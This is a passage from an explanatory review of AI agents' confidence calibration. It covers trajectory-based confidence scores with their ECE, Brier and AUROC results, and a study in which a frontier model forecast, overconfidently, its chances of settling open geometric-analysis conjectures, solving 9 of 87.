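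In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the within-task AUROC for the first three steps rose by 0.07 among tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training. But averaged over all the mixed-outcome tasks in each condition, it was only 0.506 after training, compared with 0.517 for a version trained just to write its confidence in the right format. This is weak evidence that the agent learned to recognise a failing attempt.

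### Scores built from the whole trajectory

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and calculates a score from its trajectory, the full record of its work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reduces the token probabilities from all the agent's steps to 48 features. These cover changes in confidence between steps, variation within a step, the first and last steps, and the trajectory's overall structure, such as the number of steps. A logistic regression fitted on graded attempts combines the weighted features into a confidence score.

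The better of two versions drops features that add little. The table shows its results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions in many subjects.

| Score | GPQA, ECE | GPQA, Brier | GPQA, AUROC | HLE, ECE | HLE, Brier | HLE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
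| Last step's token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| Trajectory features | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On GPQA, the trajectory features clearly improved the ranking. On HLE, AUROC rose only slightly, so most of the gain came from lowering the scores to the right level, which temperature scaling could not do. The AUROCs compare attempts at different questions, and the features include the number of steps, so some of the ranking may reflect how hard the questions are. Many features can also only be computed once the trajectory is finished, so the score is better suited to deciding whether to accept an answer than whether to stop early.

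The fitted weights transferred well between some question sets and badly between others. Weights fitted on one set of factual questions gave an ECE of 0.070 on another, slightly better than the 0.082 from weights fitted on that second set. But weights fitted on multiple-choice questions from many subjects gave an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. Zhang and colleagues fitted one model on seven question sets together and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model fitted on GAIA. The model fitted on GAIA had the better Brier score (0.233 versus 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 versus 0.647).

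### Forecasts for open conjectures

Long proofs allow the same kind of test, but the outcome is much less certain. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. The model was to choose 50 lesser-known conjectures and 50 that specialists would recognise, and to include only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions. It gave each a probability of success, then spent about three weeks trying to settle them.

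Khaitan and colleagues counted 87 of the 100 and excluded the other 13. Of those 13, eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false statements. For the remaining two, the model found a counterexample only because the conjecture's wording left out a condition that its authors had intended.

The model solved 9 of the 87, with proofs checked by computer. Its average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions.

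| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.093 for always forecasting the success rate. A common mistake was to treat a plausible first reduction of the problem as nearly a full proof.

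The forecasts, made before the attempts, had an AUROC of 0.714, so they may still help a mathematician choose where to start. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. But that is only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of closely related conjectures. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related conjectures together, using a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. They also did not establish that the model put equal effort into each problem, and extra work on the conjectures it rated highly could have raised the AUROC.

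#### The effect of letting the model choose

If the forecasts had been calibrated at every value, keeping only those of 0.5 or more would not have made them overconfident. But forecasts can be right on average over all problems and still be too high for the selected ones. Suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of solving each of 1,000 conjectures, and it forecasts 0.55 for 100 of them and 0.05 for the other 900. The average forecast is 0.1, which is correct, but if the model works only on the 100 with the higher forecast, it will solve about 10 instead of the 55 those forecasts predict.

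The result therefore applies most directly to a user who asks a model which problems it can solve. It doesn't show how overconfident the model would be on a list chosen by someone else, or whether its forecasts below 0.5 are accurate. Asking for 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of being solved may have pushed some forecasts up to the minimum, since almost half were between 0.50 and 0.59. Leaving out problems the model considered hopeless probably also made the rest harder to rank. Independent experts could test for these effects by choosing the conjectures, accepting forecasts from 0 to 1 and giving the model the same budget for each problem.
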